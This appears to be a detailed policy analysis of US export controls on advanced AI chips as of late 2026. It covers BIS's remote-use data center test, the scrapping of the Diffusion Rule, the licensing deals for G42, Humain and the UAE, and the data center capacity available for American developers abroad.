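A landlord's other customers can trigger a license requirement even from a different building, because BIS adds up compute across "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a landlord runs its Norwegian and Malaysian sites as one cloud, Chinese customers in Malaysia could create a license requirement in Norway. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves customers from the embargoed countries. A developer signing a large lease would want it to require the landlord to stay below the threshold or keep those customers on a separate network.

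The test applies to American companies too. A developer that owned a data center in Japan would need a license to rent 300 spare Blackwell Ultras to a Chinese company. This helps explain why BIS could be generous to American owners in the five named countries, since they still cannot freely rent their chips to Chinese companies.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. A Brazilian company that rented chips to TikTok for recommending videos might fall under the exemption, but it would still need a license to import the chips because BIS also named Brazil as a destination. If the Brazilian Report is right about Pecém, BIS may have named Brazil partly to cover such cases, though it has not said so.

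Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a license to continue doing so. After that they may "face future export restrictions." An American tenant in such a data center should probably find out before then what its landlord intends to do.

### Is remote use an export?

BIS has held since 2009 that letting somebody use a computer remotely is not an export, and it had to write the data center test around that view. In its view, an export happens when hardware, code or controlled technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign person. A customer who sends a calculation to a server and gets the result back has received none of these.

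This view undermined the chip controls, because from November 2023 a Chinese company needed a license to install even one H100 in Malaysia but could generally rent thousands of them there without a license.

Washington tried several ways to control remote use of chips in 2026. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January. The same month, BIS added remote-use conditions to licenses for the chips it was prepared to let into China. According to the Federal Register, applicants had to list remote users who were in, or had an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. These conditions let BIS regulate remote use only where the shipment already needed a license.

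The November rule goes further without formally abandoning the 2009 position. Wiley concludes that it leaves part of that position intact but "materially narrows the scope of the carve-out." BIS still regulates shipments and in-country transfers of chips, not the rental itself. But it now considers the data center's remote customers when deciding whether a shipment needs a license, and it treats a later switch to serving Chinese companies above the threshold as a transfer.

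BIS has a weaker legal case for requiring licenses from data centers that were already serving Chinese companies before the rule. Their chips have already arrived, and neither the user nor the use is changing. If remote use is not an export, it is hard to see which transaction the license would authorize. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable." But few operators may want to contest them, because a data center company could win in court and still be unable to buy the next generation of NVIDIA chips.

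Most of the old position still holds for American developers, and renting compute in Norway or Malaysia is still not an export. The position is less certain for developers with their own data centers abroad. BIS's test covers "direct or indirect access" to compute, which might include a developer dedicating several hundred chips to answering one Chinese company's requests. BIS would have to decide whether selling a model's answers counts as selling compute.

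### What went with the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, 18 months after BIS promised to. Companies planning for 2028 or 2029 no longer have to worry that BIS might start enforcing the Diffusion Rule's quotas and geographic shares. The restriction on frontier training outside the top tier is also gone, so an American developer can, without asking BIS, train its most advanced model in Malaysia on as many chips as it can power there, as long as it does not also rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

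BIS also dropped its control on model weights, although it had worried in January 2025 about models being stolen. In June, the eCFR text still required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. If BIS had enforced this requirement, a developer that trained a model in Texas and served it from Norway would have needed a license or a license exception for the weights as well as the chips. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has since deleted the whole entry for model weights, 4E091, from the Commerce Control List. Older restrictions on dealing with embargoed countries and weapons programs still apply.

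Few exceptions help a developer that does need a license. BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception from the Diffusion Rule, but according to Hogan Lovells it covers developing, producing and storing chips, so it would help a company that assembles servers abroad but not one that wants to run them. Another exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which BIS added to the list of usable exceptions in 2024, does not cover the strongest data center chips. A third allows replacement parts, so the owner of a licensed cluster may be able to use it to replace broken chips, but not to build a new cluster.

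Getting approval in advance is more promising. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a validated end-user program for data centers in 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, and the program may still be in effect now that the rule has been rescinded. A developer planning repeated shipments to Saudi Arabia would have good reason to ask BIS about it.

### One cluster, four countries

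An American developer that wants 100,000 Blackwell Ultras might be choosing between Norway, Japan, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. The cluster totals 6 billion TPP, more than seven times what the Diffusion Rule would have let ordinary license holders send to a middle-tier country over three years. Its size no longer affects whether the developer needs a license. In the first case, the developer buys the chips, installs them in its own building and rents none of them out.

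An American developer can build in Norway or Japan without a license or a report under the November rule, because both countries are in Country Group A:5 and BIS has named neither. In Malaysia it doesn't need a license, as a Malaysian or Japanese company would, and only has to make sure that the exporter reports the shipment. In Saudi Arabia it needs a license despite being American-owned.

If the developer rents from a foreign-owned landlord, the answer depends on who supplies the chips. Some landlords provide only a building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own chips. The developer is then still the recipient, and the answers should stay the same unless the landlord has a Chinese parent or other tenants that bring the data center under the new test. Other landlords buy the chips and rent out the compute, in which case the landlord is the recipient.

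In Norway and Japan this makes no difference as long as the landlord's ultimate parent is not in Macau or a D:5 country. It matters a great deal in Malaysia, because the landlord cannot use the American exclusion in its own right. The landlord might try to rely on its tenant, since Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users," and the developer could argue that it is the end user. But the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and in BIS's view a customer who rents compute remotely receives no item. A cautious landlord would apply for a license or ask BIS for an opinion first.

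The table assumes that the landlord owns the chips and that the data center supplies no more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. Above that amount, every entry becomes "license."

| Country | Status in December 2026 | Developer owns the chips | Foreign landlord owns them | Landlord with a Chinese parent owns them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A:5 | No license | No license | License |
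| Japan | A:5 | No license | No license | License |
| Malaysia | Named in the November rule | No license, but a report | License, unless the American tenant counts as the end user | License |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | License | License | License |

An American cloud company is in the same position as the developer in the third column, so the developer can rent chips from Microsoft or Oracle in Malaysia without anyone needing a license. A Malaysian competitor offering the same chips there probably has to apply for one. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in all five named countries.

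The developer has to apply the tests again if it later moves or sells the cluster. Shipping the chips from Norway to Saudi Arabia would be a reexport that needs a license. Selling the Malaysian cluster to a local company would also need a license, because it would be an in-country transfer to a buyer without an American parent, even though the chips entered Malaysia without a license and would not move.

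## How were the Gulf projects approved, and on what terms?

The 2023 license requirement applied to the whole Gulf, but only a handful of large licenses became public. Their terms changed over time. Microsoft's early licenses came with security conditions. By late 2025 the Commerce Department also wanted the Emiratis to invest in data centers in the United States, and American companies waited for their chips until the department had concrete plans for that investment.

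### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain export licenses for the Emirates under the Biden administration, in 2024 according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. In a post about its investments there, Microsoft says it used the licenses to install a mix of NVIDIA A100s, H100s and H200s equivalent to 21,500 A100s. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold for the strictest category. Microsoft does not say how it calculated the equivalence, but if it used TPP, this first allotment equals about 6,800 H100s.

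Microsoft credits these licenses to its work to meet the government's cybersecurity and national security conditions. It also signed a binding agreement with G42 in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in the company. The agreement covers physical security, cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. The companies consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting it, and Microsoft says it also changed the text in response to suggestions from members and staff of both parties in Congress. A contract between two private firms thus gave American officials a say in how an Emirati company protects its technology. Microsoft lists the subjects of these conditions but gives no details, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

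In September 2025, the Commerce Department let Microsoft ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in the form of GB300s, which belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra generation. Microsoft describes the safeguards as "updated and stringent" and says no other company had previously received such licenses from the Trump administration. Measured by TPP, 60,400 A100s equal about 5,000 GB300s. Including cooling and other equipment, those GB300s need about 14 megawatts, or about 7% of the 200 megawatts in Stargate UAE's first phase.

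Microsoft was probably the easiest applicant to approve, since an American company would own and run the chips. The Emirates wanted far more chips, including some for G42.

### The May 2025 framework

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, just as BIS was dropping the Diffusion Rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced that Saudi Arabia would invest $600 billion in the United States. Two days later, on May 15, the American and Emirati governments launched the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt site.

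According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. The partners would reserve the compute for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and the two governments would tighten the checks on customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that he would authorize data centers in the Emirates only if they worked with operators the US government had approved. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) quotes him naming Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division as examples.

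The Emirates also agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the Emirates, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches five gigawatts, the Emirates will have to fund another five in the United States. This obligation falls on the Emirati government, so an American developer could build in Abu Dhabi without paying for any of the matching capacity, and might rent the matching data center in Texas.

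The official announcements did not say how many chips the Emirates would get. Malay Mail (2025), carrying a Reuters report, described a preliminary agreement for 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. The American share alone could have filled a one-gigawatt site with Blackwell Ultras in less than a year. Fortune (2025) put G42's total over the whole deal at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, but warned that the terms could still change.

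The 2023 license requirement was still in force and BIS had not issued the licenses, so SemiAnalysis was premature in calling the 500,000 chips a guaranteed quota. Reuters also reported in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned any greater access to chips.

The administration and its critics disagreed about how hard it would be to keep the chips from China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the hardware was too bulky to smuggle, "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase," and that a security agreement with inspections would be enough. That is a fair answer to the fear of theft, since an inspector can count racks, but it does not address remote use. A Chinese company could rent the racks without moving them, and the framework relied on operators to check their customers. Chuck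 Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, worried about technology reaching Russia and China, but he also said that the deal "could undermine building the AI future in America," a complaint about the data centers' location rather than their security. The promise of matching investment addressed that complaint.

### Waiting for licenses

BIS took almost five months to issue the first known licenses under the framework. In the summer of 2025, according to Middle East Eye, American officials were still debating whether to sell chips directly to a company run by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan. Tahnoon is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, and chairs both G42 and the country's sovereign wealth fund. Officials feared that China could gain access to the chips through G42.

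Some members of Congress wanted the chips to stay in the United States regardless of who bought them. On July 31, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick and the Secretary of State. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025) says that they wanted to "prevent offshoring" and that they described export controls partly as a way to discourage companies from outsourcing AI. BIS had given up that aim when it dropped the Diffusion Rule's 50 percent limit.

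The chips were also delayed because Lutnick insisted that the Emiratis finalize their American investments before he gave approval, according to investingLive (2025), which summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report in early October. Sacks and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were frustrated. Within about a week, BIS had issued licenses for several billion dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips, which American customers including Oracle would use in the Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) cited an American official who said the licenses came after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States.

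Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* cited 500,000 chips in its headline and reported "tens of billions" of dollars. Bloomberg's lower figure of $5 billion cannot cover that many chips, because it works out to $10,000 each, far below the price of a Blackwell. The October licenses were better described as a first installment, and they excluded G42, whose chips BIS had not yet approved.

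The October licenses showed that an American developer's chips could be delayed for reasons that had little to do with its own conduct. Oracle's chips had to wait for a deal between the US and Emirati governments that depended on Emirati investment in the United States, which Oracle could not bring about by improving its security or customer checks.

### G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, six months after Trump's tour, the Commerce Department approved direct chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, Bloomberg, November 19, 2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

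The 35,000 chips would fill a site of about 100 megawatts. Their combined TPP is seven times that of the chips Microsoft got in September, and equal to that of about 133,000 H100s. Both companies had hoped for many more chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 a year and that Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. The Diffusion Rule would have let a trusted Emirati company hold about two and a half times as much computing power by 2027. The administration had dropped that rule's caps, but its own licensing had so far limited G42 more tightly.

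The Commerce Department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements, and said that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making them public as part of a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf. Developers hoping to rent from G42 or Humain also had good reason to want the requirements published, since they could not otherwise know what the companies had promised about tenants, inspections or access to the servers.

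Just Security attributes the slow pace to several parts of the government. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the Emirates on their investment pledges before it authorized the sales. The State Department hinted at continuing concern about sending the Emirates sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's ties to China. Deliveries were slow even after the approvals. Humain had at least some of its chips by December 2025, but G42 had received only a "first batch," of undisclosed size, by July 2026, when the framework was 14 months old.

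### The UAE rule

BIS then stopped requiring licenses from the most important buyers in the Emirates. It did so in a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* published four days later. Although the rule moved the Emirates into partner group A:5, it kept the license requirement for advanced chips there. BIS then listed the recipients to which the requirement does not apply:

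- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until April 6, 2027.

BIS set no limit on the number of chips. It expects the rule, which also covers many goods other than chips, to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year. But a single application can cover a large cluster, and in 2025 companies waited months on some applications.

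The exemption applies only if the final recipient of the shipment (the "ultimate consignee") and all end users are on the list. OpenAI can therefore send chips to its own site in Abu Dhabi, or to one that G42 runs for it. If an unlisted Emirati bank received and used some of the servers, the exporter would need a license for that shipment. Customers who only rent compute should not count as end users, since BIS does not treat remote use as an export.

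The eight American companies received broader approval than G42 did. They can also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers other sensitive goods that a data center may need, such as thermal imaging cameras for its security system. G42 and Core42 can receive only computing items. BIS's approval of the American companies also covers their subsidiaries, but its approval of G42 names only the holding company and G42 Cloud Technology. Other G42 affiliates cannot safely assume that they are covered, and neither can a joint venture that no listed company controls.

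G42's approval is temporary because BIS expects the company to become American. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Emirati officials had said G42 planned to become a US company with mainly American owners. The rule's introduction says that G42 and Core42 must reapply if they have not become US companies by April 6, 2027. BIS does not define "U.S. company," so it is unclear whether incorporating in Delaware would be enough or Americans would have to own most of the shares.

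The legal text is stricter than the introduction. Under a note beneath the list, both approvals expire automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American. Covington (2026), a law firm, reads the two passages together and concludes that becoming American in time would prevent the expiry. BIS probably meant that, but G42 would be safer with a notice from BIS. The deadline also gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before April, since the license requirement applies to shipments and transfers and would not by itself make G42 give up chips it already has.

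### Getting on the list

Other companies in the Emirates can ask BIS to add them by requesting an advisory opinion. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that subsidiaries of American companies can do this too. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The Defense and Energy Departments normally help review export licenses, but the rule does not state a role for them in these decisions.

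For STA, BIS says it will judge each request on national security and foreign policy interests and on the applicant's track record and ability to comply. It presumably uses the same test for chips. BIS still decides case by case, but it approves a company once instead of approving each purchase. An American developer that expects to keep expanding in Abu Dhabi would therefore do better to seek a place on the list than to apply for repeated licenses. A listed company would be less protected than a license holder in one respect, because BIS can change the list by amending a regulation, and it exempted this rule from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment.

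Companies on the list no longer need licenses, which the government had also used to impose conditions. Just Security objected that Chinese companies could now use Emirati data centers remotely without limit, because the earlier limits were conditions of those licenses. BIS had kept some protection, writing that a place on the list does not override the license requirements in part 744 of the regulations, which are based on end use and end user. For example, a listed company still cannot freely pass chips to a buyer with a Chinese parent.

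In November BIS added its new data center test to the same part 744, so the test should also apply to listed companies. If G42 now rents Chinese companies more compute than the test allows, its suppliers should need a license despite the July approval. That closes much of the gap that Just Security described. The test does not bring back reporting duties or standards for protecting model weights from theft, which BIS could attach to a license but did not attach to the list. Chips that arrived earlier under a license probably remain subject to its terms.

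*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as inaccurate. He has a commercial interest in the rule. But G42 would come under closer American oversight if it became a US company, as Just Security also concedes.

### Why the Emirates, and why in July?

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the upgrade mainly by the Emirates' military support. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), said the upgrade recognized the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its help to the United States, "including Operation Epic Fury," the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also said the Emirates had reaffirmed their promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

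According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, and approached the White House directly after the war began. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran did not show that the Emirates could keep a data center secure. His objection is hard to answer because, while the Emirates may well have earned a reward, their help in the war is little evidence of how well G42 screens its customers.

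Just Security concluded that the Emirates had made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on their relations with China or Russia. The rule cites their export control system and the American export control officer stationed there, but neither was new. In 2026 Washington apparently got a repeat of the 2025 investment promise, the prospect of an American G42, and whatever the Emirates had already done in the war.

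Senator Warren suspected another motive, saying in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm that also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. BIS did not put MGX on the list, so it still needs a license, but BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers.

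MGX used USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty and meant to hold its value against the dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, explains that this gave the new token a major piece of business. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That arrangement offers little reassurance because the family owns World Liberty.

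As CNBC found, the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced the decision, but nobody would expect a regulation to contain such evidence. The sequence of events is mixed evidence. The World Liberty investment came before any of the approvals for G42, as a critic would expect. But BIS then left G42 out of the October licenses and in November approved far fewer chips than G42 wanted, so if the investment was meant to buy chips, it worked slowly. The war better explains the timing in July, but it does not explain why BIS singled out one investment firm for favorable treatment, in a single sentence and without giving a reason.

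In August Warren wrote to Lutnick asking for any analysis the department had made of the risks (Senate Banking Committee 2026). She cited a Politico report that the White House had overruled warnings from career staff. She also objected that the Emirates belong to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate restrictions on sensitive goods. Freifeld of Reuters also reported that the Emirates are the only country in A:5 outside these regimes. This criticism applies more to the military and dual-use goods in the rule than to AI chips, because membership of A:5 did not by itself exempt anyone in the Emirates from the chip license, and BIS could have listed the same companies while leaving the country in D:4.

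### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia got nothing comparable in July. Every buyer there still needs a license, including the eight American companies on the Emirati list. Humain's known allowance is still the 35,000 chips it was granted in November 2025. The Commerce Department said then that it would keep supporting exports of American AI technology to the kingdom, but that leaves BIS to decide how much to approve and how quickly.

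Qatar is in the same legal position, since the July rule changed only the Emirates' entry. The White House claimed $1.2 trillion in Qatari deals in May 2025, twice the Saudi figure, but the November 2025 approvals covered no Qatari company. An American developer that wanted to build a cluster in Doha would have to apply for a license and would have no published Qatari approval to cite as a precedent.

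Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and other countries in the region to seek the same terms as the Emirates. The Saudis can offer money, as the Emirates did, but BIS also cited the Emirates' military help as a reason for the upgrade. An American developer planning a Saudi site may not have the exemption by the time its building is ready.

### Who still needs case-by-case approval?

Since July 10, 2026, the largest American companies have no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington for data centers in the Emirates, but they still need it in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The table assumes that the data center supplies no more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries, and that the company named in the first column is the final recipient and only end user of the chips.

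| Recipient of the chips | In the Emirates | In Saudi Arabia or Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | License |
| G42 and Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | License |
| MGX | License, with a promise of favorable review | License |
| Any other American company | License, unless BIS adds it to the list | License |
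| Humain and other Gulf companies | License, unless BIS adds it to the list | License |

Being American is not enough in the Emirates, although it is in Malaysia. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list, so it would need a license or a successful request to install its own chips in Abu Dhabi. It can rent from a listed company without applying for anything, and Microsoft already offers Anthropic's models from its Emirati data centers. Lacking approval is therefore only a modest obstacle to serving users, but it matters more to a developer that wants to own a large training cluster and decide when to expand it.

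Even listed developers may need BIS's approval if they rely on G42 for chips. Under the present rule, OpenAI can send its own chips to Abu Dhabi without a license indefinitely, but if G42 buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, the exemption for new shipments ends in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. A site that opens in stages over several years could receive its first chips without a license and need one for the rest. OpenAI could avoid this by buying the later chips itself or renting them from Oracle, as long as G42 does not become an end user.

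## How much room do the Gulf, Europe and Asia offer?

Permission to ship chips abroad helps a developer only if it has a building with enough power to run them, and most such buildings are in the United States. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States has taken 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but about 10 percent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. That leaves less than a fifth of the compute for all other countries together.

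These estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. It based them on customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. The records show where a chip first arrives, so the estimates can miss later transfers or smuggling.

The American share was already about three quarters in May 2025, according to an earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps that month, and the newer figures show no sign that developers have since moved away from the United States. But large data centers take about two years to build, so it is too early to see the full effect.

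Forecasts of the US share of the world's compute disagree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026), expects it to rise from about 60 percent in 2025 to 80 percent by 2028. His 2025 figure is well below Epoch AI's. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the United States slightly below 70 percent in 2031, with China at about 15, Europe at 5 and the rest of the world at 11. Even on that forecast, Europe and the rest of the world, where an American developer might go instead, would together have only about a sixth of the world's compute.

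### How big is a leading site?

The largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. In late November 2026 it had an estimated 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which is power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Meta's and Microsoft's largest sites each had between 600 and 700.

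Epoch AI also converts each site's chips into H100 equivalents and puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million. It compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so its numbers differ from conversions based on TPP, which favor chips that are fast at 4 bits.

The largest American data centers are growing quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The site then gained 300 megawatts in a few weeks, more than the whole first phase of Stargate UAE. The same ranking projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028 and that four other American sites will pass 1,500 by then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

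A foreign site would therefore need about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power to host a leading training run at the end of 2028. A one-gigawatt site could host runs fairly close to that size. A 100-megawatt site could serve many users and train smaller models, but a developer would not choose it for its most ambitious run.

Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30 to 79 percent. The rest is probably mostly at smaller sites. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold outside the United States, so it is unlikely to have missed a gigawatt of running chips in Europe or India.

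### Speed matters more than cheap power

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that data center developers care more about how soon their chips can start working than about the low electricity prices or tax breaks that governments often advertise to attract them. The paper models the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years in ten countries. For an American site worth about $10 billion, a year's delay costs $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million and losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million.

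Delay is expensive because a full 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. A developer that trains its own models also loses time on its next model. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors acknowledge that the exact amounts depend on many assumptions, but the ranking seems plausible because chips cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the total cost.

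They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, not counting any delay from the Iran war, and 24 months in the United States. Most of the other countries need two to three years, and Germany is the slowest. To host a leading cluster by December 2028, a foreign site therefore needs its approvals, and probably its grid connection, about now.

The United States could also lose its lead in speed. In the model, a one-year delay drops it from near the top to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists some of the problems at OpenAI's American sites: the Ohio town of Lordstown banned future data centers, residents opposed the Michigan site, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Such problems give developers a reason to consider building abroad even when they have no dispute with Washington.

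### What exists abroad

The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of IT power where there is one, and otherwise the builder's or a forecaster's figure. The announced totals for Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea include any company's projects, so American developers may get only part of that capacity.

| Country | Running | Being built | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 0 MW at Stargate UAE (November 2026) | 200 MW for OpenAI, in final testing (December 2026) | 1,000 MW for OpenAI by 2028; 5,000 MW for the whole campus, no date |
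| Saudi Arabia | No figure | No figure | Over 6,000 MW by Humain, no date |
| Norway | 42 MW, possibly for OpenAI (since July 2025) | 92 MW, probably for Microsoft (due late 2026) | Over 500 MW at one site by 2031 |
| Britain | No figure | No figure | Up to 90 MW at Loughton, no date; over 500 MW at one site by 2031 |
| France | No figure | No figure | About 1,000 MW or more at one site by 2031 |
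| Malaysia | 473 MW at one site, tenant unclear (autumn 2026) | No figure | Several hundred MW |
| India | No figure | No figure | 5,000 MW in three projects |
| South Korea | No major site known (June 2026) | No figure | 4,000 MW in two projects |
| Japan | No figure | No figure | Several hundred MW |
| Australia | 41 MW, tenant unclear (August 2026) | No figure | A gigawatt-scale project |

The running sites with even a tentative link to an American developer total 42 megawatts, or about 3 percent of Colossus 2. The table leaves out many smaller data centers that American cloud companies run abroad, which matter for serving users. For training, the announced column shows far more capacity than the other two, but companies can announce sites without building them.

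### The Gulf: a gigawatt near an air base

Stargate UAE has the best chance of becoming a leading training site outside the United States. In May 2025 the Commerce Department described the campus as the largest of its kind outside the country, and workers began clearing land for the first two buildings within a month. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still counted no running chips there on November 23, 2026. In early December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the two buildings, which will supply 200 megawatts, were complete. But the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

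Epoch AI expects the 200 megawatts to support the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, at a cost of $7.6 billion, and the full gigawatt to support about 2 million by January 2028. The full gigawatt would provide more compute than any site has today. But if the record for compute at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest American site will have the equivalent of nearly 6 million H100s by then.

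January 2028 also looks early. Epoch AI based that date on a satellite image from November 2025 and on the hope that work on eight more buildings would start soon afterwards. According to Telecompaper, the builder finished the first two buildings a year later and was only then starting to mobilize for the next phase. Those two took about 18 months. If the other eight begin in early 2027 and take as long, the gigawatt would be ready in the second half of 2028 at best, or around the end of the year if the builder staggers the work. There is no newer image of the site, so some of the buildings may already be further along.

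The Iran war added a risk to building in the Gulf that is separate from export controls. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked.

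The Emirates are now revising the plan, which originally put five gigawatts on one campus of 26 square kilometers. Four of Reuters' sources said the project would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and buildings underground or inside mountains. G42 responded that work on the campus was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the Emiratis were to a final decision or what the changes would cost.

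Spreading the chips across several sites would hurt training more than serving models to users, because training needs its chips close together. Two people told Reuters that the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster, should continue at its present site with added protection, and that the rest would be spread out. If so, OpenAI would still get one gigawatt in one place, but the other four gigawatts would be much less useful for a single large training run.

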